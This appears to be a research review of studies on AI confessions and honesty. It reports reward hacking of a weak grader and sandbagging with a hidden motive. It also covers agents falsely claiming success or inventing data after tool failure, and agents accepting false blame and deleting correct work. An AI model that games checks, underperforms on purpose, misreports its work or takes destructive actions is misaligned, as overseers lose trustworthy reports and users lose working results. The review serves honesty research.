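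Training explains only part of the accuracy of models' confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They told a judge model which bad behaviour to look for, and it sorted the confessions into five categories, from a clear admission that the behaviour had broken an instruction to a flat denial. Training made clear admissions more common when the model had misbehaved, mainly in place of confessions that expressed uncertainty about whether anything had gone wrong. It changed little when the model had behaved well, because the model seldom made false confessions even before training.

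So an untrained model would probably have admitted much of the same misbehaviour if asked. The comparison also can't show whether training made the model more honest or just more thorough, since a model that checks its work more carefully will be unsure less often.

### Why the truth might be easier to sell

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that fools the grader with its answer will usually still confess honestly, because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

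In the paper's example, a model faces a hard programming task. It has a 10 percent chance of writing a function that honestly passes the tests and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. The model then has to write a confession. Suppose a denial would also fool the grader half the time. If the model instead shows exactly how it cheated, and the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheat earns more than denying it.

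A grader that is easy to fool can therefore still work, as long as it accepts the truth more often than a lie. Barak and colleagues think it usually will, because checking one fault the model has pointed out is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar comparison with small models. In their logic puzzles, a bluff earned a fixed reward, while an honest verdict earned a larger one only if a checker accepted the working that came with it. Honesty should survive if

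chance of acceptance × reward for honesty > reward for bluffing

No run above this threshold ended in a collapse of honesty, across seven combinations of model and task. Just below it, the outcome depended on whether a real checker decided the honesty reward, not only on the average reward. When an honest verdict was initially worth 95 percent as much as a bluff, all four models trained with a real checker became less honest at first, then recovered because practice raised their acceptance rate from 77 percent to about 86. Four other models received the honesty reward at random, with the same initial average, and all of them collapsed into bluffing.

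Rewarding honesty more generously early in training also helped. On harder puzzles, when an honest verdict earned 92 percent of the reward for a bluff, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 percent and never recovered to above 47 percent. Models first trained with a reward given only for valid working stayed at least 67 percent honest when switched to the same 92 percent ratio. The models were giving verdicts on puzzles, not confessing mistakes, but the results suggest that a developer could reduce the reward for honesty once a model is good at earning it.

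The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to explain. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that, if it left this out of its confession, the grader would notice 1 percent of the time. If the grader would misunderstand an honest explanation and mark it down 5 percent of the time, the model will score better on average by omitting the tampering and confessing to a few small faults instead.

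### A grader that could not count

OpenAI tried to make the method fail by using a weaker model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks resembled the chef's letter, and the weak grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to exploit this, for instance by labelling sentences with the word counts the user had asked for. As training went on, the grader caught fewer bad answers.

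The confessions improved over the same period. By the end, the model nearly always admitted that it had got the word counts wrong, even though the grader it had learned to fool also scored its confessions. This is good evidence for the argument about the easiest reward, because the grader's quality cannot explain the difference.

However, this result comes from a favourable case, because even a poor counter can check one sentence once the model has said which one is wrong. A misleading summary of a long legal file would take far more work to check. Some of the improvement may also have come from the cheating itself, since a model that uses the same trick each time has less to be confused about than one that miscounts by accident.

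### What confessions miss

Almost all of the missed confessions that OpenAI examined happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty does not help models or hospital staff report mistakes they have not noticed. Barak and colleagues found that the model was more likely to confess properly when it had misbehaved intentionally.

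Training made clear admissions less common in one test, which was about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The test included a warning that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They could still matter a great deal, because a developer who reads only that the answers were wrong may conclude that the model is incapable when it is holding back.

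A confession can also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning, which many developers monitor, sometimes reveals these. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor given the confession, either alone or with the reasoning, often did worse than one given only the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Several of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not misconduct, so a confession would not necessarily mention it. However, OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

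OpenAI calls this work a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computing power. The method does not need examples that people have labeled honest or dishonest, so Barak and colleagues hope to add it to ordinary training on a large scale.

### Immunity that covers cheating

Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a human caller, the model gets a reward for confessing and keeps what it gained from the misconduct.

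Confession training goes well beyond the legal protection that Denmark and the Netherlands give people who report aviation incidents. The Dutch law does not cover intentional acts, whereas confession training also protects deliberate cheating and seems to work best in those cases. The equivalent in a hospital would be a nurse who falsified charts to earn a bonus, admitted it, kept the bonus and received another for her honesty.

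Under that rule, hospital staff would soon falsify many charts. Confession training avoids the worst of this problem because the second reward does not affect the answers. But the first reward still does, so a model that is rewarded for cheating will keep learning to cheat. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. In the weak-grader experiment, the model's answers became more deceptive while the model became more open about them.

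That may be an acceptable trade-off if someone reads the confessions and acts on them. A company could warn the user or discard the answer. A developer could also fix the grader so that the trick earns no reward in future, without lowering the score of the answer that exposed the problem. A hospital does much the same when it redesigns a confusing drug label after a nurse reports a mix-up.

### If admissions began to count against the model

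Developers will also be tempted to penalise the answers that models confess to. The effect would depend on whether the penalty trains the model's answers or its confessions.

Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 point, and the grader accepts 90 percent of honest admissions and 50 percent of denials. Admitting to cheating then earns 0.4 points more than denying it, on average. If the developer deducts more than 0.4 points from the confession's score for each admission, denying earns more. If the developer had another way to detect cheating that caught 20 percent of denied cheats, and deducted a further point for each, admitting would earn more until the deduction for it reached 0.6 points.

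The developer could instead deduct the points only from the answer's score. Training would still reward honest confessions, but it would also favour answers that do not lead to confessions. Some of those answers would be honest, but others might contain cheating that the model does not recognise or cannot explain, the kind that confessions already miss.

No published study seems to have trained a model to confess and then used the confessions against it. The closest is *hacktrace* (2026), which penalised a small coding model according to a monitor's estimate of whether it had cheated. The monitors it compared included some based on self-reports. Without a penalty, 82–91 percent of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. With a strong penalty from the study's own monitor, that share fell to 1–5 percent, and honest passes rose from 5–8 percent of attempts to 27–32 percent.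 Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating. These figures show that penalties can reduce cheating, but they do not measure whether a model would keep admitting it.

Other research suggests that penalizing admissions would be risky. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents were more deceptive in all three kinds of task when their instructions gave them an incentive to deceive. In one case, the instructions warned that honestly reporting unfinished work would bring an immediate penalty, but they also added deadline pressure, so the warning may not fully explain the increase.

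*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined versions of a model from different stages in the development of OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained each version to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. An early version behaved much the same either way, but a later version's willingness to lie depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. If a developer began penalizing models for what they confessed, and descriptions of this practice entered the training data, later models might confess less even before they were penalized themselves.

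Penalising cheating seems safer when the developer has detected it without relying on the model's confession. *Countdown-Code* (2026) did this with a fixed penalty, and cheating also fell on two sets of programming problems not used in training, from 38 to 15 percent on one and from 14 to 3 percent on the other. However, confessions are most valuable where the developer has no such way to detect cheating.

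### Telling an agent that it may fail

Most users of AI models cannot retrain them, but they can change the instructions. Changing instructions matters most for agents that rely on tools such as search engines and databases. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents and found that all of them sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they had not.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool that never returned anything usable. The agent had to look up information it could not get any other way, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. A second model classified a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false excuse for withholding one. Across 688 tasks, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest, but the rate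 depended heavily on what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout message | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| A mark showing that the value was redacted | 45.3% |

In every row except the top one, the tool also reported that the request had succeeded. The agent was honest when the tool reported the failure, but went wrong when it had to infer the failure itself.

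Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by adding a short instruction that the agent begin with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Results improved on 92 tasks and got worse on one. An instruction to check the result, without a status line, reduced dishonest responses only to 6.5 percent. They think the status line works because it gives the agent an accepted alternative to answering. The improvement was smaller when they added the line to the standard instructions of three existing agent programs. In the worst of these, the rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent.

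In the same month, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) reported a less comforting result in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. They tested ordinary instructions, a request to be open about failures, and a form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next step. People assessed all 3,600 responses.

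| | Ordinary instructions | Request for openness | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success falsely | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The models could see that the tool had failed, yet under ordinary instructions they claimed success in more than a fifth of responses. Pressure from the user probably explains most of the difference from the zero rate that Sethi and colleagues found. On tasks that required a choice between fixed options, the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested falsely claimed success 85 percent of the time. The published averages imply a rate of roughly half when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. When the user asked neutrally or only stressed urgency, the rate was close to zero. The tasks differed for each kind of pressure, though, so some may have been harder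 to answer honestly.

The form also had a more consistent effect across models than the request did. Asking for openness reduced false claims from 34 to 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5 to 20.5 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. The form kept all six models at 2 percent or below. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording and the layout together, so it is unclear which change reduced the false claims.

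Every tool in both studies failed, so an agent that reported failure every time would have done very well. Neither study can show how often the new instructions would make an agent report failure after a tool had worked.

### When asking is not enough

Telling a model to be honest can make it mention a problem without making it take the problem into account in its answer. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 records of unfinished work. In each, a narrow database search had returned results, a broader one had not yet done so, and the user asked a question that only the broader search could answer. With no added instruction, the model ignored the missing results in 73 cases. Adding "Be honest in your response" reduced this to 9. With that instruction, however, the model mentioned the gap but still answered from the narrow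 search in 83 cases, and it clearly said that the answer was not available yet in only about 8. The last figure is rough because the judge model was unreliable on that category.

Rocchia also asked for a structured record alongside the answer, with a place to list anything unresolved. In 70 of the 100 cases, the model wrote there that nothing was outstanding. When it left the missing results out of the answer, it never listed them in the record either. Asking for a second report is therefore not enough to make a model disclose what it omitted from the first. OpenAI's confessions differ in that the model writes them after the answer and has been trained to make them accurate, and these differences might matter.

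The model could evidently detect the gap. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked it directly whether any search had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 records. A direct question can work very well, but someone has to suspect the problem already to ask it.

Instructions may achieve even less when honesty conflicts with the agent's job. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that represented employees with information to keep confidential. Without an added request for honesty, 30 agents made false claims. With the request, 28 did, but slightly more misled others in subtler ways. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

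### Admitting faults that are not there

A model can also admit failure too readily. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about bad habits, such as inventing citations, that they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of these habits in 17.5 to 20 percent of answers, while two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5 percent.

False admissions can outnumber true ones when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails at 10 tasks out of 100 and admits 9 of the failures. If it also falsely admits failure after 20 percent of its successes, that adds 18 false admissions. Two-thirds of its admissions will then be false, and a busy supervisor might reasonably stop reading them.

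Agents may also try to repair what they have wrongly admitted to breaking. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent did correct work, then was told by someone, or read in its files, that the work had caused a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but couldn't access the facts needed to settle the matter. It should have left the work alone and asked for more information. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. A simulation then made 60 connections to the site, which all worked if the agent had kept the certificate and all failed if the agent had removed it.

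The test covered 14 models, including these seven:

| Model | Accepted false blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The two columns measure different failings, accepting the blame and damaging correct work. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work more than twice as often as it accepted the blame, and in more than half of the cases of damage it had already cited the evidence that the work was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the website had no replacement certificate and deleted the existing one anyway. The weakest models more often accepted the blame before damaging the work.

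Accusations did more harm when they came from someone in authority. An employee might similarly apologise to a senior colleague for an error she didn't make, though she would perhaps hesitate longer than an agent before taking the website down. Agents were also somewhat less likely to defend work they had just built and checked than work they had inherited with saved evidence.

Mao and colleagues then added a rule that the agent must produce new evidence it could check itself before undoing verified work. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, acceptance of false blame fell from 39 to 17 percent and damage from 42 to 13 percent. Damage fell slightly further, to 11 percent, when irreversible actions were automatically blocked if the agent seemed to be giving in.

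But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that rejected them all would have got a perfect score. The evidence rule might make agents better at judging accusations, or just more likely to reject any accusation. To find out which, researchers would need to include true accusations and count how many real mistakes the agents still admit.
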